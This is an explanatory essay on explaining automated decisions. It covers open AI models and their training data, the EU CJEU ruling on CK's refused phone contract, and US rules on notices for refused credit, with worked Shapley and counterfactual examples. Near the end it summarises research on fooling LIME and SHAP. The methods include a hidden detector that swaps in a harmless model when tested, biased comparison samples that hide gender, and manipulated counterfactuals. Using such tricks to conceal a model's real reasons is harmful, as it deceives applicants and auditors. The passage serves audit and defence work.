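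Even a perfect method for tracing an answer to training documents would only produce a ranked list of them. That might satisfy a newspaper that wants payment for its articles, but it wouldn't tell a user why the model combined those documents into its answer. To explain that, researchers have to study the model's internal calculation. Most of Olmo's answers therefore remain unexplained, even though its data, code and weights are public.

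### Objections to publishing everything

Published training data can include other people's work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted, personal and toxic material easier to find. This partly helps copyright holders, because they can search for their own work, which they can't do with the summaries from OpenAI and xAI.

The Swiss team responded by removing material before training. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what not to copy. In January 2025 the team looked up these files for up to two million of the largest websites and excluded data from those that blocked AI crawlers, including older copies. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data. If the team couldn't retrieve a file, it treated the site as available. The method also doesn't help a novelist whose book somebody else posted on a site that allows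 crawling.

To stop Apertus from reproducing its training data, its developers excluded about 2% of tokens from the error calculation, so the model has gaps in any text it might otherwise memorise. They tested the method by planting passages from Project Gutenberg books in the data, each between 1 and 128 times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it prevented word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions.

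Privacy is less well protected. The team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, which software can recognise by their format. Names, home addresses and medical histories have no fixed format, so many will remain. The original pages were already public, but a searchable collection makes personal details easier to find, and people may not know they are in it.

Another objection is that open models can be misused. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that criminals can use them for cyberattacks, though defenders can use them too. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't withdraw them. This is an objection to releasing weights, so it applies equally to open-weight models, many of which are more capable than Apertus. Publishing the data and code as well adds little danger for a model like Apertus, but it would matter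 more for the most advanced models because it would show others how to build one.

Companies also worry that publishing their data would help competitors. The release of Olmo and Apertus doesn't refute this concern, because neither developer depends on selling its model. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open AI infrastructure, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), and Apertus is trained on a public supercomputer. Landay sees a greater danger in a few companies controlling the best models and deciding who may use them. Fully open models somewhat reduce dependence on those companies, but *Open for Business* (2023) argues that even the most open systems don't by themselves secure competition or oversight. Both still require money for processors and for people to check the models.

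### How well open models perform

Ettinger and colleagues compared their strongest model with others in late 2025. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32 billion weights) | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | Apertus (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 96.2 | 95.4 | 36.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 9.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 27.9 |
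| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 70.2 |

Olmo came close to Qwen, an open-weight model of the same size, despite training on about a sixth as much data. Apertus scored far below both, but Olmo is also fully open, so openness alone can't explain the gap. One likely reason for it is that Olmo 3.1 Think writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Ai2's previous model, which wasn't built to do this, scored 49.2 on MATH. The Swiss team behind Apertus also put more effort into languages other than English, which make up about 40% of its training data.

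The best open-weight models have since become much larger. In August 2026 Stanford HAI named Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as one of the two most powerful. Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of the largest Apertus model and almost 90 times that of the largest Olmo 3.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also process images and audio and is better at reasoning than the first version. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads but at most mixed success in practice. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents. The model is strong in languages, and using it lets officials keep sensitive papers away from commercial providers. Liip, a Zurich software agency, found version 1.5 more useful than its predecessor but still hasn't used it for clients, mainly because its answers don't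 stick closely enough to the sources it is given. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that works with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

AI Singapore built on Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what was in the training data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data and that this affects performance. Imanol Schlag, one of Apertus's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is to give organisations something trustworthy to build on, not to compete with the most advanced commercial models.

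## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

A customer rejected because of a score usually wants the reason for her own result, which she can't find in a published training dataset. EU data protection law lets her ask for it. The leading case on what explanation she should get began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk.

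### From a €10 contract to the EU's highest court

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the law by failing to explain the score or, at least, to give sufficient reasons for not explaining it.

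That decision became final, but the agency still added nothing. The City Council of Vienna, which enforces such orders, rejected CK's application because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) eventually ruled on the case, lists the expert's minimum:

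- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same number of points

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answers against other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's opinion for the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), this meant at least 25 comparable cases, none of them anonymised.

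According to the information CK had received, her credit rating was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay even €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency had given her false information.

The Vienna court sent its questions to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU put them on hold for more than a year while it decided a German case about credit scores. Meanwhile, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the Federal Administrative Court that had ruled for CK in 2019, suspended another complaint to wait for the answer in her case. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won. Because the CJEU only interprets EU law, the case then went back to the Vienna court, whose order doesn't appear to be public.

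### When a score counts as a decision

CK's claim rests on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

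A credit agency could object that it only supplies a number and that the phone company or bank makes the decision. But the phone company usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the number. If the objection succeeded, the person might not get an explanation from either.

The CJEU rejected the objection in the German case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling after the credit agency involved. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that this puts the duties under Article 22 on the agency as well as the lender. CK could therefore demand an explanation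 directly from Dun & Bradstreet.

### What the agency has to explain

The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful information", so the CJEU compared its language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese texts suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The German and English words can also mean "easy to understand". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company has to satisfy all of them. It read "logic" broadly, as the procedure and principles a company uses to get from personal data to a result.

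The Court gave more weight to the purpose of the right, since a person can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. It therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". In effect, the law demands a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of how credit scores generally work isn't enough.

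A company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't plead that its model is too complicated to explain.

The ruling is in some tension with the Vienna expert's view that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and the rules for turning her data into values. But the Court ruled out only the "mere communication" of a formula, and I don't think this stops a national court from ordering a company to supply the formula along with a readable explanation.

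The Court suggested a simpler approach. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It helps someone who wants to contest a decision because it shows her which data mattered. But several changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the agency could mention only the least embarrassing one. It might tell a customer that she would have passed without an unpaid bill, but not that she would also have passed with an address in a richer district. The ruling doesn't specify which changes a company must report, so a national court would do well to name them in its order.

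CK has a separate right to see the personal data itself, which would let her correct a wrong date of birth. The Court added that she could also demand the profile the agency made for the phone company if the agency had withheld it, and that the agency had to explain any difference between that profile and the rating it had reported to her. The Court didn't give her the other customers' scores that the expert wanted her to have. She can therefore check the inputs, but she needs an authority or a court to find out whether the agency has described the calculation truthfully.

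### A letter that fails and a letter that could pass

Both of these letters are invented. The one that would fail combines the agency's actual phrase about equal weighting with a formula:

> We assessed your creditworthiness with a recognised statistical method. It uses 41 items of socio-demographic data, all weighted equally. Your probability of default is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₁))). The value of w and the way we convert your data into x₁ to x₄₁ are trade secrets.

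The customer can't tell from this which facts about her counted, whether they were correct or what would have changed the result. Adding the value of w would hardly help her. A letter that could pass is not much longer:

> On 4 March we gave the phone company a score of 41 out of 100 for you. It refuses customers who score below 50. Everyone starts with 70 points. You lost 18 for an unpaid bill of €85 from 2023, 7 because you have lived at your address for only five months, and 4 because you are under 25. We used no other information about you. We set the points by comparing past customers who paid their bills with those who did not. Without the unpaid bill you would have scored 59, and the company would have accepted you. If you had lived at your address for two years, you would have scored 48, which is still too low. If the bill is not yours, you can send us proof and an employee will review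 your score.

With this letter, the customer can dispute the bill or argue that deducting points for her age is discriminatory. The only formula in the letter is a subtraction. The agency needs to know the phone company's cut-off to write the letter, so the two companies have to cooperate.

A national court would still have to decide whether the letter is adequate. The letter could also be well written and false, since nothing in it proves that the bill actually lowered her score by 18 points. CK's own case shows that this worry is reasonable, because the rating the agency sent her contradicted the one that led to the refusal of her contract.

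### How a court weighs trade secrets

When CK's dispute began, Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a company's trade secrets. According to Richard de la Tour's summary of the case, Austria's Supreme Court regards the algorithm behind a profile as a trade secret. Together, these rules could have left people with very little right to an explanation.

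The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion of this kind. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person gets to see all of it or only part.

Such an explanation is easier to reconcile with commercial secrecy than the public summaries xAI is fighting in California, because it goes to one person and covers one result. A rival learns little from knowing that one customer lost 18 points, but someone who collected thousands of such letters could reconstruct much of the points table. The agency therefore has a stronger claim to keep the whole table secret than to withhold the entries that apply to CK.

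The Vienna court had already pointed out that if only a judge sees the secret part, CK can't check it herself and may find it harder to contest the decision. Like readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic, she has to rely on an intermediary with better access. Unlike METR, though, a court doesn't need the company's permission to look.

### Whether the GDPR contained such a right at all

Legal scholars had argued about this since before the GDPR took effect in 2018. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied that the regulation contained a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Only Recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, expressly mentions an explanation "of the decision reached". The European Parliament had proposed putting the right into the binding text, but the final version left it out.

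Wachter and her co-authors also compared Article 15 with Articles 13 and 14, which use the same words about "the logic involved". Those articles mostly require companies to inform people when collecting their data, before there is any decision to explain. Wachter and her co-authors therefore concluded that the phrase must refer to how a system works in general. On their reading, CK could have learned what kinds of data the agency used and how it generally combined them, but not why it had given her a low score.

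Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be neatly separated from explaining the decision. If a model always produces the same output for the same input, a person who fully understands the system and knows her own data can work out why she got her result.

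The CJEU's reasoning is much closer to Selbst and Powles's. The court derived the content of the right from the need to contest decisions, and held that it covers the individual result. It agreed that the three articles belong together, but didn't conclude from this that Article 15 covers only general information. It relied on Recital 71 to interpret the binding text, although the recital couldn't have created a right by itself.

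How detailed an explanation must be is still debatable. *The Right to Explanation (2025)*, an article on the AI Act, still describes the existence of a true right under the GDPR as contested, and reads the relevant articles as giving people information but no substantive right to a detailed explanation. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the ruling, but the second has some merit on the question of detail. The CJEU summarised the Vienna court's question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation", but its answer doesn't use the word "exhaustive".

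Wachter and Mittelstadt soon proposed, with Chris Russell, that companies give people counterfactual explanations, the form that the CJEU later suggested for CK.

### Austrian decisions since the ruling, and a proposal to change the GDPR

Two weeks after the ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial services about the duty. In a dispute about an energy contract, a later decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025) gave a company four weeks to explain which of the complainant's data it had used for a score, what mathematical and statistical principles it had used to calculate it, and how much each item mattered. The decision required the explanation to be "complete" as well as understandable, which sounds stricter than the CJEU's call for concision. The complainant also asked for a ban on the automated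 decision, but didn't get one.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports on a credit agency that denied making automated decisions at all. The court found the agency in breach, because calculating a score is an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on the score.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) has since narrowed the right in practice. According to the VwGH (2026), a person can demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) only if an automated decision was actually made and significantly affected her. It isn't enough that a score might harm her. The court took this view in December 2025 and again in June 2026, in a case where the lower court hadn't established whether there was such a decision or how it had affected the person concerned.

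This makes sense if an explanation is meant to help someone contest a decision, since without a decision there is nothing to contest. But a person who worries about her score before she applies for a mortgage can't use this right to find out how the agency calculated it, though she can still ask for her personal data. If the lender refuses her, she may first have to establish how much it relied on the score, and only the lender has that information.

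In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a rewording of Article 22. Under the new wording, companies could make an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make such decisions easier to justify, but people would keep the right to contest them. The Datenschutzbehörde predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03* (2025) that the Council and Parliament would negotiate over the package for at least two to three years, which would delay any change until the end of 2027 or later.

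### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right doesn't cover many decisions in which a human makes the final choice. The AI Act has a separate right that covers some of them. The European Commission reproduces its wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Solely automated ones, including a score on which another company draws strongly | Those based on an AI system's output, even if a person makes them |
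| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data processing, such as a credit agency | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

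Both rights apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Under Article 86, the person must also consider that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes the assessment of people's creditworthiness, but a scorecard whose points staff set by hand might not count as an AI system, although the GDPR would still cover it.

Suppose a bank employee sees an applicant's low score, reads her file, calls her employer and then refuses the loan. If the score was only one of several things he seriously considered, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply. Under Article 86 the bank would have to tell her what part the score played and what else counted against her. But the duty falls on the bank, which may know little about how the credit agency produced the score, so she could learn that a low score hurt her application but not why it was low.

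Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, and *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, conclude that the GDPR takes precedence wherever it grants a right to an explanation. CK would therefore still have to rely on the GDPR today.

BEUC argues that the ruling in her case should also guide the interpretation of Article 86, because both laws are about "meaningful" explanations that people can use. The argument is persuasive on how clear explanations should be. But BEUC also wants the explanation to help consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to a regulator. A letter about one refusal will rarely reveal biased data. BEUC's request for official guidelines is more practical. The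 Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian manual for businesses, notes that Article 86 has no detailed instructions on how to comply.

It isn't clear whether the right to an explanation already applies. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX, so it should apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part.

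The reasons for the delay favour the earlier date. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, legislators cite missing technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused her. But the duty to explain depends on the classification rule, which exempts some systems on the Annex III list, and it would be odd to hold a company to that duty before the rule is in force. The Commission doesn't seem to have settled the question publicly.

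*Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that systems already on the market before the new date generally become subject to the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If this exemption extends to Article 86, a bank that keeps using an unchanged credit model from 2026 might never have to explain a decision under the AI Act, even after December 2027.

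## A refused loan in the United States and how its reasons are calculated

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before the European right that CK relied on. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give refused applicants reasons. This requirement applies whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011.

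### What the notice has to contain

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The same duty applies when it closes an account or declines to raise a credit limit. The reasons it gives must be specific and include the main ones. The lender can't just say that she missed the minimum score or didn't meet its internal standards.

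The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons given for a refusal "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that marked an applicant down for her old car has to write "age of automobile", even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently.

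A lawful notice can therefore be as short as "debt ratio, income, length of credit history". CK's right in Austria goes further, because the credit agency has to describe the procedure it applied to her data. But most Americans who are refused a loan get their reasons, or an offer of them, within a month, while CK had to go to court.

If the lender used a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to say so. The lender must also disclose any credit score it relied on and the key factors behind that score. These factors don't count as reasons for the refusal, since a lender can refuse someone with a good score for another reason.

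Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to give applicants the reasons so they could improve their finances or correct a mistake.

### Two circulars that no longer apply

Machine learning made it possible for a lender to refuse someone a loan without knowing why. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) made clear that this is no defence. A lender may not use a model for a credit decision if the model is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. According to an endnote, post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for more opaque models.

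The next circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the closest item if it isn't the true reason. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts low income. A bank that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to name the kind of shop instead of writing "purchasing history".

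The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The Federal Register (2025) notice gives the same three reasons for all of them: the bureau now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it needs less guidance because it is cutting back its own enforcement, and it sees no reason to keep guidance merely because companies have relied on it. The notice does not criticize either circular specifically, and it describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, still described both as rescinded in its comments to members of Congress (NCLC, 2026).

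The withdrawal didn't change the duty, because the circulars, by their own terms, created no legal requirements. The statute, Regulation B and the commentary on notices all remain. The rule against ticking the nearest item, for example, comes from an appendix to Regulation B. NCLC argues that lenders must still explain decisions made with AI, as does the National Fair Housing Alliance in NFHA (2026). Both groups campaign for stricter rules, but they seem right about the current duty. It has no exception for complex models, and a lender that doesn't know which factors its model used can't describe them accurately.

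When the guidance was withdrawn, applicants lost its worked examples and its warning about post-hoc explanations, which has no equivalent in the commentary. They also have less reason to expect the CFPB to act, since it announced it wouldn't prioritise cases against companies that depart from the guidance. Other regulators and state attorneys general can still enforce the law, and applicants can sue.

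### What changed in 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, doesn't change the section on notices, but it does change what an applicant can do with the reasons. Regulation B used to recognise claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral criterion counts as discrimination because it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Under the new rule, ECOA doesn't allow such claims, though it still forbids lenders to use a neutral criterion as a deliberate proxy for a characteristic such as race.

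Suppose a model gives lower scores to people with short credit histories, and this mostly affects recent immigrants. Their lawyer could once have used a notice listing "length of credit history" as a starting point for a claim based on national origin. Under the new rule, the lawyer would need evidence that the lender intended to disadvantage them, which a list of reasons will rarely provide.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, so the courts may reject the CFPB's reading. NFHA sued over the rule in May. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

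Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them and let them correct errors. But a lender that sends the federal notice also satisfies the state's notice and disclosure requirements for the same decision, according to the law firm Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*. If showing the data is one of those requirements, the law may add little for refused borrowers.

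The advocacy groups want Congress to go further. NFHA proposes that lenders publish a list of the variables their models use, or at least keep one for inspectors. NCLC wants people to have a right to reasons when a landlord rejects them as tenants or a bank refuses to give them an account. Under current federal law, a landlord who rejects someone because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied it, but doesn't have to say what in the report led to the rejection.

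### How Shapley values divide a score

To write an accurate notice, a lender has to work out which facts lowered the score and by how much. Take an invented lender that uses this formula:

score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands of dollars) − 3 × (debt ratio) + 5 × (years of credit history)

The debt ratio is the applicant's debts as a percentage of her annual income. An applicant with an income of $40,000, a debt ratio of 45 and two years of credit history scores 600 + 80 − 135 + 10 = 555. The pass mark is 600, so the lender refuses her.

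All three facts helped produce the score of 555, but the reasons it is low can only be given by comparing it with another applicant's score. Suppose the average applicant earns $60,000, has a debt ratio of 30 and has ten years of credit history. That applicant scores 680, which is 125 points more than the refused applicant. The lender can start from the average applicant and swap in the refused applicant's facts one at a time. Changing the income lowers the score by 40 points, changing the debt ratio lowers it by 45 and changing the credit history lowers it by another 40, for a total of 125.

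The order of the swaps makes no difference with this formula, but it does if the facts interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 30 points from anyone who has both a debt ratio above 40 and less than five years of credit history. The refused applicant now scores 525. If the lender swaps in her debt ratio first, it lowers the score by 45 points, and her credit history then lowers it by 70 because the extra deduction applies only once both are in place. If the lender swaps in her credit history first, it lowers the score by 40 points, and her debt ratio then lowers it by 75.

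Shapley values solve this by averaging over every possible order. Debt comes before history in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is the average of −45 and −75, or −60. The value for history is −55, and for income it stays at −40. The 30-point deduction is split equally between the two facts that triggered it. The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

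Here φᵢ is the contribution of fact i, n is the number of facts, and the sum covers every group S of facts that leaves out i, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the average score when the facts in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the comparison group. The last bracket is therefore the change in average score when the applicant's fact i is added to those in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i. With three facts, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one fact, and 1/3 when S contains the other two.

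Lloyd Shapley devised the method in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) to divide a group's gains from cooperation among its members. He proved that it is the only method with certain reasonable properties. For instance, the contributions add up to the total, and a fact that never changes the score gets zero. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised its use for machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), under the name SHAP.

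Three facts form only eight groups, but 100 inputs form more than 10³⁰, which is too many to compute one by one. Software usually samples some of the groups or exploits the structure of the model. Shapley's proof takes v as given, so it doesn't determine whom the lender should compare the applicant with, and this choice can change the answer.

### One applicant, two main reasons

The lender could instead compare her with people who only just passed. Suppose that their average income is $65,000, their average debt ratio is 50 and they have four years of credit history on average, which gives exactly 600 points. With the original formula, without the extra deduction, the contributions are:

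| Fact | Refused applicant | All applicants (average) | Contribution | Applicants who just pass (average) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands of dollars | 40 | 60 | −40 | 65 | −50 |
| Debt ratio | 45 | 30 | −45 | 50 | +15 |
| Years of credit history | 2 | 10 | −40 | 4 | −10 |
| Score | 555 | 680 | −125 | 600 | −45 |

Her main problem is debt when she is compared with all applicants, but income when she is compared with those who just passed. Both calculations are correct. Her debt ratio even helped her in the second comparison, because people who just pass in this example tend to have larger debts than hers and make up for them with higher incomes.

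The commentary on Regulation B permits both comparisons. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". For a formula that only adds up points, these shortfalls are exactly the Shapley values in the table. A lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to either.

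This matters because the notice is partly meant to let applicants correct mistakes. Suppose the lender confused her with somebody else, and her real debt ratio is 30, so she should have scored 600 and got the loan. If the lender compared her with all applicants, the notice would list debt and she could discover the error. If it compared her with those who barely passed, the notice would list income and credit history, both correct, and she would have no reason to ask about her debts. She might still find the mistake in her credit report, if it came from there.

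Under the commentary, lenders may not leave out any principal reason, but they may choose the method that determines which reasons are principal, so the rule gives her little protection here. Even with a single comparison group, a small change in the group's average can alter the ranking. If the average debt ratio of all applicants were 32 instead of 30, she would lose 39 points for debt, and debt would no longer be the main reason.

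### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation, the kind the EU's highest court suggested for CK, avoids comparison groups. It describes a change to the applicant's own facts that would have led to a different decision. The refused applicant was 45 points short, and each of these changes would have been enough:

- a debt ratio of 30 instead of 45 (15 × 3 = 45 points)
- an income of $62,500 instead of $40,000 (22.5 × 2 = 45 points)
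- eleven years of credit history instead of two (9 × 5 = 45 points)

Smaller changes can also be combined to add 45 points. A debt ratio of 36 would add 27, an income of $44,000 would add 8, and two more years of history would add 10.

These statements are more useful to her than a list of factors, and they show why Shapley values make poor advice. Lowering her debt ratio is probably the quickest way for her to get a loan, yet debt made a positive contribution when she was compared with people who just passed. Both results can be true because the Shapley value measures how she differs from the comparison group, while the counterfactual measures what would happen if her circumstances changed.

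A lender offering a counterfactual still has to choose from countless combinations of changes, and it may not know which are realistic for the applicant. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out that changing one fact often changes others. The refused applicant owes $18,000, which is 45% of her income. If she earned more and owed the same amount, her debt ratio would fall too, and she would pass with an income of about $49,500. If the lender told her she needed $62,500, the figure for an unchanged debt ratio, it would be describing its formula correctly but overstating the income she needs by $13,000.

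American law doesn't require lenders to provide counterfactuals. A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it doesn't have to calculate how much that factor would need to change for the loan to be approved.

### When explanation methods disagree

SHAP is one of many post-hoc methods. Another, LIME, slightly varies an applicant's facts, records how the complex model's output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on the same models and cases. One of their datasets came from German credit records. They measured, among other things, how many of the most important facts two methods shared, and whether the methods agreed on the order of these facts and on whether each one raised or lowered the output.

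The methods often disagreed. Most of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their own work. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and found that they had no principled way to choose. Some trusted the method they considered better in theory, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition. The second habit would be a problem in a bank because it favours reasons that sound plausible over true ones.

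Disagreement between the methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that eight popular methods all approximate the complex model with a simpler one, but differ in which variations of the case they consider and how they measure error. So they partly answer different questions, like the two comparisons in the loan example. This is a good reply to the charge that the methods are arbitrary, but it does little to help an applicant who receives only one answer without knowing which question it answers.

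Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues later proved a more serious limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic tasks, such as predicting whether a small increase in one fact would raise or lower the output. This is a worst-case result, and lenders' models may behave better. FinRegLab, a research organisation, tested explanation tools on credit models with Stanford researchers and found in 2022 that some tools did identify facts related to the models' predictions, though none was best at everything. A lender that wants to rely on such a tool would have to test it on its own model, as the CFPB asked in its withdrawn endnote.

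### How a lender could hide a reason

SHAP and LIME both test a model on made-up applicants, often by mixing facts from different people. Some of the combinations are unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness by training a detector to distinguish real people from made-up ones. If the detector classified an applicant as real, a biased model made the decision, in one experiment by gender alone. Otherwise, the decision came from a harmless model that used a different fact. The explanation methods mostly received the harmless model's outputs, so they often reported a harmless fact as the main reason for decisions that depended entirely on gender, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

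Other researchers have since developed ways to detect this trick, among them Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023). A lender that used the trick would be committing fraud, and an inspector who read its code would also find the detector and the second model.

*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), by Gabriel Laberge, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, describes a subtler method that changes only the sample of people SHAP uses for comparison, not the model. A carefully chosen sample made a sensitive fact such as gender look less important and still passed statistical tests designed to detect tampering. This is closer to what a real lender might do, because every lender has to choose a comparison group and can usually find a respectable reason for its choice.

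Counterfactual explanations can also hide unequal treatment. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and two of their earlier co-authors trained models for which the usual search found equally difficult changes for two groups of people. From a slightly different starting point, the search found much easier changes for one group. An auditor who looked only at the ordinary explanations would have thought the model treated both groups alike.

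### Opposed interests

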